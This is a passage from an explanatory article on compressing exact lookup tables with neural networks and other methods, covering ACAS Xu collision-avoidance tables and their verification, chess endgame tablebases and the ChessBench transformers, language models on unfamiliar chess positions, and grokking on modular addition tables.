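Julian and colleagues also tested the table and the networks in simulated encounters with noisy sensors. In 1.5 million encounters, the large network had 1.27 near-collisions per 10,000 and the table had 1.55. The network also gave fewer alerts and reversed turn direction less often.

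The small networks did worse at first. They were simulated in 10 million encounters against the revised table:

| System | Near-collisions per 10,000 | Encounters with an alert | Reversed turns | Split alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised table | 1.472 | 67.1% | 2.7% | 9.7% |
| 45 networks, first version | 1.846 | 56.7% | 4.8% | 7.0% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 1.564 | 61.0% | 4.4% | 7.5% |
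| After also training with later adjustments | 1.451 | 65.1% | 3.1% | 8.0% |

In the first improvement, Julian and colleagues removed a penalty from the training data and applied it to the network's output instead, using a short geometric formula. The penalty keeps an alert from ending while the aircraft are still on course to pass within 4,000 feet, but it creates a sharp edge in the table's scores, which a small network reproduces badly. The asymmetric loss had also widened the gaps between advisories so much that ACAS Xu's in-flight adjustments to the scores no longer changed the outcome as they should. The second improvement, which largely fixed this, was to include those adjustments when choosing the "best" advisory for training.

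The final networks beat the table on every measure except reversals. Julian and colleagues attribute such results to the networks' smooth output, which fills the space between grid points better than nearest-neighbour lookup. This is plausible, but the figures don't clearly show it. With all encounters weighted equally, the table had 1,472 near-collisions and the final networks had 1,451, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Fewer alerts can also mean that a network has copied the table poorly. The first version gave the fewest alerts of all but had 25% more near-collisions than the table.

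### A less favourable comparison in 2026

Boniol and colleagues compared five of the best-known ACAS Xu networks with their tables, point by point. The networks agreed with the tables in 92.3% to 98.5% of states where the advisory was "clear of conflict", but in only 57.4% to 70.0% of states where it was a turn. Large regions of the grid are clear of conflict and easy to learn, so a high overall agreement rate can hide many errors in the states where a turn is needed.

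These figures are much worse than the 90–94% reported in 2018, but they almost certainly come from a different table. A verification project used the 45 networks in 2017, three years before the standard that Boniol and colleagues cite for their grid. The networks cover nine vertical times, while the newer tables cover ten. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) also describes the networks as a compression of an early prototype. Boniol and colleagues don't mention the difference in tables. They also don't say whether they tested each network only at the vertical time it was made for, which could greatly affect the figures.

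Some of the disagreement in 30% to 43% of the turn states may come from the networks faithfully copying older advice, so these figures can't be taken as the error of neural compression. The test does show that these networks can't replace the newer tables. The 90–94% figure came from the single large network, not the array of small ones. A fair measurement would require training new networks on the 2026 tables and comparing them with those tables at every point.

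### Binary decision diagrams

Boniol and colleagues propose compressing the table with binary decision diagrams, a method that reproduces its advisories exactly. A binary decision diagram stores a yes/no function as a network of tests on its input bits and keeps only one copy of identical parts.

Take a function of three bits that returns yes if x and y are both 1 or if y and z are both 1. Its complete table has eight rows. A decision tree that tests x, then y, then z has seven tests and eight endings:

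- If x is 1, the answer is simply y, so the tests on z do nothing and can go.
- If x is 0 and y is 0, the answer is no, so another test on z can go.
- If x is 0 and y is 1, the answer is z.

Four tests remain: one on x, two on y and one on z. Testing y first reduces this to three. If y is 0, the answer is no. If y is 1, the diagram tests x, then tests z only if x is 0. This diagram gives the right answer for all eight rows. For a fixed order of the variables, each function has exactly one reduced diagram, so two functions are equal exactly when their diagrams are the same.

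An ACAS Xu state becomes 30 bits: four for the vertical time, four for each speed, and six each for the distance and the two angles. Boniol and colleagues number the grid values with a Gray code, in which neighbouring values differ in a single bit. Going from 3 to 4 changes all three bits in ordinary binary (011 to 100) but only one in a Gray code (010 to 110). Because neighbouring encounters usually have the same advisory, the Gray code lets the diagram share more of its parts.

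They then build one diagram for each advisory, which returns yes for exactly the states where the table gives that advisory. Every state has one of the five advisories, so they can drop the largest diagram and use its advisory whenever the other four return no. The order of the tests affects the size here too. For the table whose previous advisory is a strong right turn, a better order reduced the diagram from 902,180 tests to 483,638. That order put the bits for vertical time last, which suggests that they affect the advisory least. Splitting the networks by vertical time, as in 2018, may therefore not have been the best choice.

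The finished diagrams became about 1.5 million lines of program code, which Boniol and colleagues checked against every table entry. The times in this table come from 10 million random states on a desktop computer:

| Representation | Size per table | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 944 MB | 123 µs | 7,964 µs |
| Neural networks | 0.5 MB | 1.6 µs | 3,010 µs |
| Decision diagram | 1.8–2.8 MB | 0.45 µs | 2,640 µs |

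Part of the saving comes from leaving out the scores. A plain list of the winning advisories, at one byte per state, would take about 90 megabytes per table, and the diagrams are still 32 to 50 times smaller. On four small onboard computers, which couldn't hold the full table, the diagrams took 3 to 7 microseconds on average and the networks took 72 to 514.

Boniol and colleagues say that their diagrams, which leave out the scores, work with one intruder but can't combine scores for several. By the same reasoning, the diagrams can't do the weighted calculation for uncertain sensor readings. The researchers estimate that adding the scores would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The networks approximate both the scores and the advisories, so the two methods don't compress quite the same thing.

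### Checking rules on the whole table

A decision diagram also makes it easy to check whether the table follows a general rule. One such rule is that the system must order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. The computer combines three conditions: the rule applies to the state, the table gives a certain advisory there, and that advisory breaks the rule. If no state satisfies all three, the rule holds everywhere on the grid. Otherwise, the diagram gives a specific encounter that breaks the rule.

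Boniol and colleagues checked ten rules that the 2017 verification project had proposed for the networks. Six held on every table to which they applied, including the one about an intruder directly ahead. Four failed on at least one table, and looking up the failing encounters in the original tables confirmed this. Rules that the earlier project had proved on some of the networks turned out to be false for the tables.

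The difference in versions again prevents us from concluding that the networks improved on the table, since an older table may have followed the rules. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the rules that specialists expect it to follow should count as correct, a question that copying the table exactly does not answer.

### A network with a list of its errors

A third approach keeps the network and adds a small table of the grid points where it is wrong. The program checks this table first and runs the network only for points that aren't in it. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built these combinations, which they call safety nets, for two simplified open-source systems, one horizontal and one vertical. They deliberately trained and tested the networks on the same complete list of inputs because they regard the task as compression,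 not generalisation. Overfitting does no harm when there are no other inputs.

The horizontal networks were right at 99.65% of about 2.2 million points, and the vertical ones at 97.77% of about 36 million. With the errors stored, both systems are right at every grid point. The horizontal system then takes up 4.8 megabytes and the vertical one 223 megabytes.

Christensen and colleagues compare these sizes with the 4 gigabytes needed for a full ACAS X table, but that table covers far more states. A plain list of advisories for the simplified systems, at one byte per point, would take only about 2 and 36 megabytes, less than the safety nets. The error table is wasteful because it must store each error's position, at around 280 bytes per entry in the vertical system. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a tighter format would reduce the vertical system to about 20 megabytes. The combination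 could still save space on a larger grid, but these two examples don't show that it would.

The guarantee covers only the grid points. For inputs between them, the program rounds to the nearest point, whereas the original versions of the two systems blended the scores of neighbouring points. Rounding also removes the smooth output that Julian and colleagues credited for the networks' good results in simulation.

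### Following an encounter to its end

A single correct advisory isn't enough to prevent a collision. The aircraft turns, which changes the encounter, and a second later the system issues another advisory. Closed-loop verification follows this sequence for all starting positions in a given range.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, checked the safety of the 45-network system. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude and at fixed speeds, and that the intruder flies straight. They divided the starting positions into 198,764 small regions and calculated an outer limit for everywhere the aircraft could go from each. After 12 days of computing, they had proved the system safe for 90.3% of the starting positions. The rest remained undecided because the outer limits include paths that no aircraft would take.

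Bak and Tran let the speeds vary too and worked backwards from near-collisions. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which in effect turns the networks back into a large lookup table. For every group of near-collisions, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and kept the cases in which the networks would have given the necessary advisory. It repeated this until the aircraft were outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet. They then re-simulated any path that got that far, using the original networks without rounding the inputs.

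The search usually found a real near-collision in less than a minute, even though it assumed perfect sensors and instant turns. In one case, a fast intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already clear of its path. The networks produced a series of right-turn advisories that brought the ownship back into the intruder's path, and the aircraft passed within about 250 feet of each other. In another case, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. These values represent the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the same jump causes errors in their horizontal networks and suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle as inputs instead.

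Random simulation finds few of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters with random starting positions and speeds. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near-collisions on average. When the altitude difference was changing, the average was 0.07, or about one in 21 million encounters. The backward search found such a case with the ownship flying at 964 feet per second, more than twice as fast as in any near-collision among the random encounters. The search also proved that the version with rounded inputs had no near-collisions when the ownship's speed was limited to 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second.

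The networks remain a common test case for verification tools, as in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026). Bak and Tran did not run the original table, so it is unclear how many of the failures come from the compression. At least one may have another cause, since the network ordered a slow ownship to turn as soon as a fast intruder came within range, and the two still nearly collided. Bak and Tran suggest extending the range in that case, which would mean adding encounters to the list.

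## Chess: stored endgames and fifteen billion labelled moves

ACAS Xu needed a grid because two aircraft can be any distance apart. Chess positions can be listed without rounding, since each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece. The rules also determine a correct result for every position, even if nobody has worked it out. Whether a table is practical depends mainly on the number of pieces. Programmers have listed every position with up to seven pieces, counting the two kings, and stored the results. A game starts with 32 pieces, and for most of the game there are far too many possible positions to list.

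### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase is a lookup table for positions with few pieces. For each position and each side to move, it gives the result if neither player makes a mistake. Most tablebases also store a distance, such as the number of moves to checkmate. The labels come from retrograde analysis, which Richard Bellman proposed for chess in 1965. It starts with positions in which the game is over and works back to the positions that lead there.

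The ending in which White has a king and queen against Black's lone king is small enough to follow by hand. Chess players name each square with a letter from a to h for its column and a number from 1 to 8 for its row.

1. The program lists every arrangement of the three pieces twice, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks the checkmates. In one of them, the white king is on c6, the queen is on d7 and the black king is on d8. The queen attacks the black king and every square it could flee to, and the white king protects the queen from capture.
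3. It marks each position with White to move in which at least one move gives checkmate. With the kings on c6 and d8 and the queen on g7, White plays the queen to d7. If the black king is on b8 instead, White plays the queen to b7.
4. It marks each position with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a win that White already has. With the black king on c8, the white king on c6 and the queen on g7, Black can only go to b8 or d8, and White gives checkmate in both cases.
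5. It marks each position with White to move in which at least one move leads to a position from step 4. If the white king is on c5 and the other two pieces are on g7 and c8, White moves the king to c6 and gives checkmate a move later.

The program then repeats steps 4 and 5, each time one turn further from checkmate. White needs only one winning move, but Black is lost only if every move loses. White can force checkmate within ten moves from any winning position in this ending. When a round adds no new marks, all the unmarked positions are draws. In some of them, Black can capture an unprotected queen. In others, Black is not in check but has no legal move, which is a draw under the rules. This happens, for example, with Black to move, the black king on a8 and the queen on c7.

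Tables for larger endings depend on tables for smaller ones. A capture turns a four-piece position into a three-piece position, so programmers complete the three-piece tables first and look up the results of captures there. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board becomes another piece, usually a queen, which also leads to a different table. A separate program then checks that every entry agrees with the entries for the positions one move later.

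Building the tables takes no judgement about chess, and the labels are exact under the rules used to compute them. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The longest known win with seven pieces takes 549 moves without that rule, and a table that leaves it out will label some positions as won that are drawn in a real game. The tables also assume that neither side can still castle, which is almost always true so late in a game.

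### From three pieces to eight

Three pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 = 249,984 ways. Without pawns, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the result, so the program only has to consider ten squares for the black king. The white king then has at most 60 legal squares and the queen 62, which leaves no more than 37,200 arrangements. With pawns, only mirroring the board left to right preserves the result, because pawns move in only one direction, so the program has to consider 24 squares for one of the pawns.

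Even with symmetry, each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by a large factor. The sizes in this table are for Syzygy, a compact tablebase format by Ronald de Man, and the last is an estimate.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 KB |
| 4 | 125 million | 4.3 MB |
| 5 | 25.9 billion | 980 MB |
| 6 | 3.79 trillion | 160 GB |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 TB |
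| 8 | 38,200 trillion | about 2,000 TB |

Bojun Guo and de Man completed the seven-piece tables in 2018, and the chess website Lichess offers them free, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The tables take up only about a third of a bit per position, because similar positions often have the same result and so compress well. The choice of label also affects their size. In 2012, a Moscow team covered nearly all seven-piece positions with tables that give the number of moves to checkmate, and those took 140 TB. Syzygy instead stores the distance to the next capture or pawn move, which is what a player needs to know to win within the fifty-move rule.

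Nobody has completed the eight-piece tables. In *Tablebase suggestion*, de Man (posting on a computer-chess forum as syzygy, 2026) estimated that the largest pawnless tables need 37.2 TB of working memory at one byte per position. If two pieces of the same colour are identical, the requirement halves to 18.6 TB, still far more than an ordinary computer has.

Marc Bourzutschky avoided the problem by choosing an easier part of the list. His tables cover eight-piece positions with at least one white pawn and one black pawn facing each other in the same column. These pawns block each other, so a program can fix the pair on two squares and work on one small batch of positions at a time, using about 80 GB of memory. According to Lichess' *Op1*, the finished files take up 63 TiB, or about 69 TB. They contain only about 1.3% of all eight-piece positions, but Lichess estimates that they include about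 half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. A list can therefore cover a far larger share of the inputs that occur in practice than of all possible inputs. In the same discussion, syzygy noted that work has also begun on nine-piece positions with two such pairs.

Perfect labels do not always help much. A forum user named Jouni posted the results of 50,000 fast games between two copies of the chess program Stockfish, only one of which could use the six-piece tables. The copy with the tables won 13,853 games and lost 13,671, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Even without the tables, Stockfish plays well enough in most of the endings it reaches.

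### The middle of the game

A chess player can also look up openings, because masters have played the same first moves thousands of times. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measured how much of a game stored openings and endgames cover. They simulated 50 games in which an engine chose among its three best moves, and counted a position as covered if it occurred in a database of 2.7 million master games or had at most seven pieces.

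Coverage was high at first but fell quickly. It was lowest around move 30, with about 20 pieces on the board, and began to rise again around move 49, when some games were down to seven pieces. Between the opening and the endgame, a player has no stored answer for most positions.

Claude Shannon, who wrote one of the first papers on computer chess, estimated in 1950 that there are roughly 10^43 possible positions. A count from 2021 puts the number nearer 5 × 10^44. The seven-piece tables hold 4 × 10^14 positions, a tiny fraction of either total. At one position per silicon atom, a table of 10^43 positions would fill a solid cube almost 60 kilometres on each side.

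### What fifteen billion labels cost

For positions in the middle of the game, the best available oracle is a chess engine such as Stockfish, which searches many turns ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a small neural network. Unlike a tablebase entry, its answer is an estimate, which usually improves with more time.

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish to label ChessBench, a dataset made from 10 million games that people played on Lichess. After removing duplicates, they had about 530 million boards. For every legal move on every board, they ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds and recorded the player's estimated chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled moves, which take up 1.2 TB.

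One processor would take 766 million seconds, or about 8,864 days, to compute 15.3 billion labels at 0.05 seconds each. A thousand processors would finish in nine days. The average board has about 29 legal moves, so labelling one board takes about 1.4 seconds. At that rate, labelling 10^43 boards would take about 5 × 10^35 years. A billion machines, each a billion times as fast, would reduce this to about 5 × 10^17 years, still more than 30 million times the age of the universe.

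Giving Stockfish more time to produce each label would not necessarily have improved training. Ruoss and colleagues trained small networks on labels from a million games, with different time limits for Stockfish. The network trained on labels made with 50 milliseconds per move solved 84.0% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 83.3% for the one trained on labels made with 500 milliseconds. Label quality was apparently not the limiting factor for networks of that size.

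### A network that plays without searching

The largest network has 270 million adjustable numbers, or parameters. Its input is a 77-character description of the board plus one possible move. It outputs the probability that Stockfish's label falls into each of 128 equal intervals between 0% and 100%. A short program uses these probabilities to compute the expected chance of winning for every legal move, then plays the move with the highest value, without trying out any sequence of moves.

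Ruoss and colleagues measured playing strength with Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available game points. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move in the solution is right. The ratings in this table come from games on Lichess, mostly against other programs.

| Player | Rating against programs | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network with 9 million parameters | 2054 | 88.9% |
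| Network with 136 million parameters | 2156 | 94.5% |
| Network with 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move (the oracle) | 2713 | 99.8% |

The largest network also played 174 fast games against people and reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. This isn't directly comparable with the 2713 of the oracle, the engine that labelled the network's training data, because the oracle's rating came from games against programs. People on Lichess rarely play against programs, so ratings in the two groups may not match. People also tend to resign lost games, so the network doesn't have to finish them, and they may punish its occasional tactical mistakes less severely. Ratings against programs are the fairer comparison, and the network's is 414 points below the oracle's.

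### Why the network is not a lookup table

Ruoss and colleagues tested the network on 1,000 games from a different month. Of the boards in those games, 14.7% also appear in the training data, mostly because players repeat popular openings. Only 1.33% of the puzzle boards appear there.

A lookup table of all 530 million training boards and their best moves could give the first move for at most 1.33% of the puzzles and would have to guess on the rest. A guess among about 30 legal moves is right around 3% of the time, and most puzzles require several right moves in a row, so the table would solve fewer than 5% of the puzzles. The network solved 95.4%, including at least 94% of the puzzles from starting boards that were not in its training data. If the labels had been random, as in the coin-toss example at the start, the network would have been guessing on all of those puzzles.

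The network is also too small to hold a plain copy of its training data. Each label is one of 128 intervals and takes 7 bits to store, so 15.3 billion labels take 107 billion bits. At 32 bits per parameter, the network has fewer than 9 billion bits. This size difference is weaker evidence than the puzzles, because labels with a pattern compress well, as the tablebases do.

Another result suggests that remembered openings contribute little. Opening positions recur often in ordinary play, and Ruoss and colleagues had removed these duplicates from the training data. When they instead trained a small network on boards at their natural frequency, it solved only 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% without repeats. The repeats took up training time that would have been more useful for new boards.

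The overlap figures rule out a table that answers only on an exact match, but not a program that copies the answer from the most similar stored board, much as ACAS Xu rounds to the nearest grid point. Such a program would probably play chess badly, because moving one pawn by one square can turn a winning move into a losing one. Training the network without a whole kind of board, then testing it on that kind, would give stronger evidence.

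### What the network did not learn

The network fails on 4.6% of the puzzles, 23 times as many as its oracle does. Each increase in size helped, but the last, from 136 million to 270 million parameters, added less than one percentage point. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger networks would close the gap or whether closing it requires a different design.

Two other weaknesses come from the inputs and labels, so more examples of the same kind would not fix them. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input describes only the current board. The same board can therefore require different moves in different games, and no single label is right for both, whether a table stores it or a network learns it. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that scores a move as a draw if it would cause the third repetition, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid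 the repetition.

The other weakness appears when the network is winning easily. The training data give every forced checkmate a 100% chance of winning, whether it takes three moves or thirty. Training therefore doesn't favour the faster one, and the network may switch between plans until it draws or even loses. Tablebases avoid this by storing a distance along with the result. For games on Lichess, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish, which searches ahead, to choose among the top five moves when all of them had more than a 99% chance of winning. The network's ratings from those games therefore include a small contribution from search.

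An assumption about the structure of chess can replace some of the learning. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) compared three ways of telling a small network how squares relate to each other. The usual method adds a learned label to each square. With it, the network predicted 57.4% of the moves in the test data. Their preferred method lets the network learn a separate relation for each pair of squares, so that two distant squares on the same diagonal can be as closely linked as neighbours. This raised accuracy to 59.3%, a slightly larger gain than doubling the network's size gave.

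With this design, Monroe and Chalmers's network of 240 million parameters solved as many puzzles as the largest ChessBench network while using about a thirtieth of the computation per move. Most of that saving comes from scoring all the moves in one run, whereas the ChessBench network needs a separate run for each legal move. When both networks score the moves one by one, the ChessBench network uses 1.7 times as much computation as the newer one, rather than about 33 times, but solves 93.5% of the puzzles compared with 97.6%. The newer network also trained on far more data, about 100 billion positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe et al., 2026) reports that a later version added over 100 Elo points to the engine Leela Chess Zero.

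### Removing a kind of board from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input absent from its training data. From the training data, they removed boards that clearly show a pawn has been promoted, either because a player has more pieces of one type than at the start, such as two queens, or because a player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Only 0.43% of the ChessBench boards are of these kinds.

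They then trained a new network with 270 million parameters on the rest. Each board's label was its single best move, and the network had to choose from all 1,968 moves that any piece could ever make, without being told which were legal. They compared its moves with those of a newer version of Stockfish. The last column counts only boards with at least ten legal moves.

| Boards | Move is legal | Matches engine's best move | In engine's top ten |
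|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test boards | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Puzzles with either pattern | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The network's legal moves show that it learned something more general than a list of boards. No training board had two white queens, but the network still made a legal move on such boards about 97% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a 2026 paper on a network of the same size, describes this kind of result in its abstract as robust rule-based reasoning. "Robust" seems too strong, because a player who makes a legal move 97% of the time has only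 a 30% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row. All four illegal moves on the puzzles involved a pinned piece, which may not move because that would expose the king to attack.

The drop from 56% to 30% in matching the engine's best move is harder to interpret. Mészáros and colleagues compared the newer Stockfish with the ChessBench labels on 100 ordinary boards, and the two agreed on only about 63% of them. Even a perfect copy of the training labels could therefore be expected to score only about 63% on such boards, not far above the network's 56%.

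Boards with promoted pieces also come from later in the game than most others. Mészáros and colleagues argue that late positions offer fewer good moves and need less planning, which should make it easier to agree with the engine. If so, the drop understates the effect of unfamiliarity. Their argument has some support, since nearly a fifth of the boards with too many pieces had only one or two legal moves, where even a random choice matches the engine at least half the time. On the other boards, agreement was probably closer to a quarter.

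A player with an extra queen is usually winning by a wide margin, and dozens of moves may then lead to checkmate. The engine's first choice is partly arbitrary, and so is its top ten, so a strong player could disagree with it on most of these boards without making a mistake. The ChessBench labels have the same problem, because Ruoss and colleagues broke ties between equally good moves arbitrarily.

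The puzzles help separate these explanations, because nearly all of them have only one good move at each step. In puzzles with the removed patterns, agreement with the engine was just 2.8 percentage points lower, and the share of complete solutions fell only from 58.8% to 54.7%. This suggests that much of the 26-point drop on the other boards comes from having many good moves rather than from unfamiliar pieces. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the puzzles with promoted pieces had slightly shorter solutions and may have been easier. A better test would compare boards with and without promoted pieces that have the same number of legal moves and the same advantage, and measure how much each chosen move reduces the chance of winning.

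The network chose moves poorly on the most extreme boards, where Mészáros and colleagues gave White 3 to 15 knights and 2 to 4 rooks against a lone black king. Its moves were still legal 90% of the time, but only 2% matched the engine's best move and 13.8% were in the engine's top ten. Such a board may have about 70 legal moves, in which case a random legal move would be in the top ten about 14% of the time.

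Chess960 shuffles the pieces behind the pawns at the start of the game. Complete games are more informative than the 88.8% in the table, because a player has at most 20 legal first moves and the engine seriously considers only about 12 of them, so almost any sensible move is in the top ten. In a tournament against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network scored 61% in standard chess and 36% in Chess960. In Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, it scored 15% against versions of a related engine. It still made legal moves in 96% of its Horde turns, so its ability to move pieces legally carried over much better than its strategy.

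The network that produced these results was a much weaker player than the largest ChessBench network. It trained on one label per board instead of one per legal move, and its Lichess rating was only 1550. Ruoss and colleagues had also found that training on best-move labels gave the weakest play. A network trained on all 15.3 billion values might cope better with promoted pieces.

### Language models on unfamiliar positions

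Pleiss and colleagues asked a similar question about general language models, which learn from huge collections of text and not from a chess dataset. The companies don't publish that text, so nobody outside can remove boards from it or count the overlap. Pleiss and colleagues instead made three sets of 500 positions that the training text was increasingly unlikely to contain:

- Familiar positions come from openings and occur in at least 1,000 games in the database of master games.
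- Near positions come from ten random legal moves by each side and don't occur in the database.
- Unfamiliar positions have both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

Each model received a text description of the board and had to give the best move. Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn. They capped the loss at 1,000 and scored illegal moves as a loss of 1,000.

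| Model | Illegal: familiar | Illegal: near | Illegal: unfamiliar | Average loss: unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% | 989 |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% | 849 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% | 838 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0% | 0% | 12.4% | 287 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% | 830 |

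Every model did worst on the unfamiliar positions. The GPT figures are for moves written as a start and end square, and the other two models' figures are for standard chess notation, so small differences between companies' models mean little. Pleiss and colleagues consider the illegal moves their best evidence, because a good move may be harder to find on an unfamiliar board, but a knight moves by the same rules on every board.

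However, the three sets also differ in how often the player to move is in check, which is the case in 54% of the unfamiliar positions and 0.4% of the familiar ones. A player in check must get out of it at once, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are illegal. Depending on the model, positions in check account for 57% to 97% of the illegal moves on unfamiliar boards. Without them, the difference is smaller but doesn't disappear. GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves still rises from 32.7% on near positions to 51.7% on unfamiliar ones.

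Claude's 72% rate of illegal moves is also partly due to a limit on answer length. Pleiss and colleagues limited its answers to 1,024 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. On 200 of the 500 unfamiliar positions, Claude reached the limit because it wrote out its reasoning first, against the instructions. Without those answers, the rate is 54.3%, although the remaining positions may be easier.

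Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, greatly improved GPT-5's results. When Pleiss and colleagues raised its reasoning setting from minimal to moderate, its average loss fell from 56 to 9 on familiar positions, from 441 to 70 on near ones and from 838 to 287 on unfamiliar ones. It used about 3,400 tokens per familiar position and 17,000 per unfamiliar one.

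Pleiss and colleagues report that each 1,000 tokens reduced the loss by 22.5% on familiar positions but by 3.8% on unfamiliar ones. They take this as a sign that reasoning mainly helps a model use what it has memorised. Their figures suggest otherwise, because the largest absolute improvement was on the unfamiliar positions, where memorised games help least, and illegal moves there fell from 65% to 12.4%. Harder problems would also need more tokens for the same relative gain, whether or not the model had memorised anything.

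The low reasoning settings limit what the study can show about language models in general. Pleiss and colleagues ran Gemini and Claude only at their lowest available settings, and GPT-5 no higher than its moderate one. The high error rates therefore come from models that answer almost immediately. The study also has no human players for comparison, so it can't show how much a person's moves would worsen on the same random boards.

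Leela Chess Zero, which Pleiss and colleagues used as a reference, made no illegal moves in any of the 1,500 positions. An ordinary program works out the legal moves from the rules, and the network only helps choose among them. Pleiss and colleagues suggest that future work also give language models the complete list of legal moves, to separate mistakes about the rules from mistakes about strategy.

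## Arithmetic tables: learning from part of a complete list

Researchers can measure a network's accuracy on a small arithmetic table exactly, whereas they have to estimate a chess network's errors from a sample because there are too many boards to test. Single-digit addition has only 100 cells, and a program can compute all the labels instantly, so researchers can train a network on some of the cells and test it on all the rest. They do have to hold some cells back to measure accuracy on new inputs. When d'Ascoli and colleagues gave their network complete tables of yes/no functions, they couldn't measure this because the tables already included every input.

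Many of these studies use modular addition, which adds two numbers and keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number. If that number is 10, then 7 + 8 gives 5, and every answer is one of the ten digits. The network receives the digits as ten arbitrary symbols, without any information that 8 comes after 7, so it has to find any pattern in the table itself.

### Grokking

In 2022, Power, Burda and colleagues reported that small networks trained on part of such a table soon answered all their training cells correctly but still did badly on the held-out ones. With much longer training, their accuracy on the held-out cells rose too, sometimes to nearly 100%. The researchers called this delayed generalisation grokking. When the training data included a smaller share of the table, a network needed much more training before it got the held-out cells right. Grokking is possible only because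 the table has a pattern, since a network can only guess at held-out cells if the labels are patternless.

Grokking also depends on weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks the network's parameters. A common explanation is that one rule for the whole table needs smaller parameters than storing each cell separately, so the shrinking favours the rule. In *Small Enough to Know Everything*, Ootani (2026) trained networks with 12,000, 1 million and 50 million parameters on modular addition. With weak weight decay, 10 of 12 small networks, 8 of 12 medium ones and only 1 of 12 large ones grokked within the limit of 15,000 passes through the training data. With weight decay ten or thirty times as strong, every network grokked within that limit.

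Single runs are unreliable evidence in this field. In earlier work, Ootani found that changing only the floating-point environment, for example by running the same program on different hardware, reversed the outcome for 16–19% of random starting points. The new study therefore reports how many of 12 runs succeeded in each condition.

### A computed ceiling

Because the table is so small, a program can also compute how well any learner could do on the held-out cells. The program lists every pattern of a chosen type that agrees with the training cells, then calculates the best average accuracy a predictor could achieve if any of these patterns might be the true one. Ootani calls this accuracy the recoverability ceiling.

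Ootani held out 30 of the 100 cells. If they are scattered over the table, the other 70 cells determine them, and the ceiling on accuracy is 1.00. If they include the whole row for 7, no training cell has 7 as the left-hand digit, so the network can't learn what the symbol means there. With one such row missing, 20 of the held-out cells are recoverable and 10 are not, and the ceiling is 0.71. It falls to 0.43 with two rows missing and 0.14 with three. These figures imply that the best predictor gets one in seven of the unrecoverable cells right. Guessing at random among ten digits would get one in ten right, and the preprint doesn't explain the difference.

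A run counted as grokking if the network got at least 70% of the held-out cells right on two consecutive checks. The last three columns give the number of runs, out of 12, that grokked.

| Rows held out | Ceiling | 12 thousand parameters | 1 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The drop after the first row is largely due to the 70% threshold. It requires 21 correct cells, so a network with one row missing needs at least one lucky guess even if it gets all 20 recoverable cells right.

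Ootani also compared each network's final accuracy with its ceiling. In 144 tests, one for each run in the table, no network was significantly above its ceiling. But with only 30 held-out cells, the test can detect only a large excess. At the 5% level, a network with a ceiling of 43% would have to get about 23 cells right, or 77%, to be significantly above it. One small network with two rows missing reached 70% on two consecutive checks. The ceiling is an average, so lucky guesses can take a single run above it.

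The ceiling also depends on which patterns the program allows. A learner that assumed the order of the digits doesn't matter could get 7 + 3 from 3 + 7, which is in another row, so the "unrecoverable" cells would be easy. The networks could in principle have found this shortcut, but even the one with 50 million parameters showed no sign of using it.

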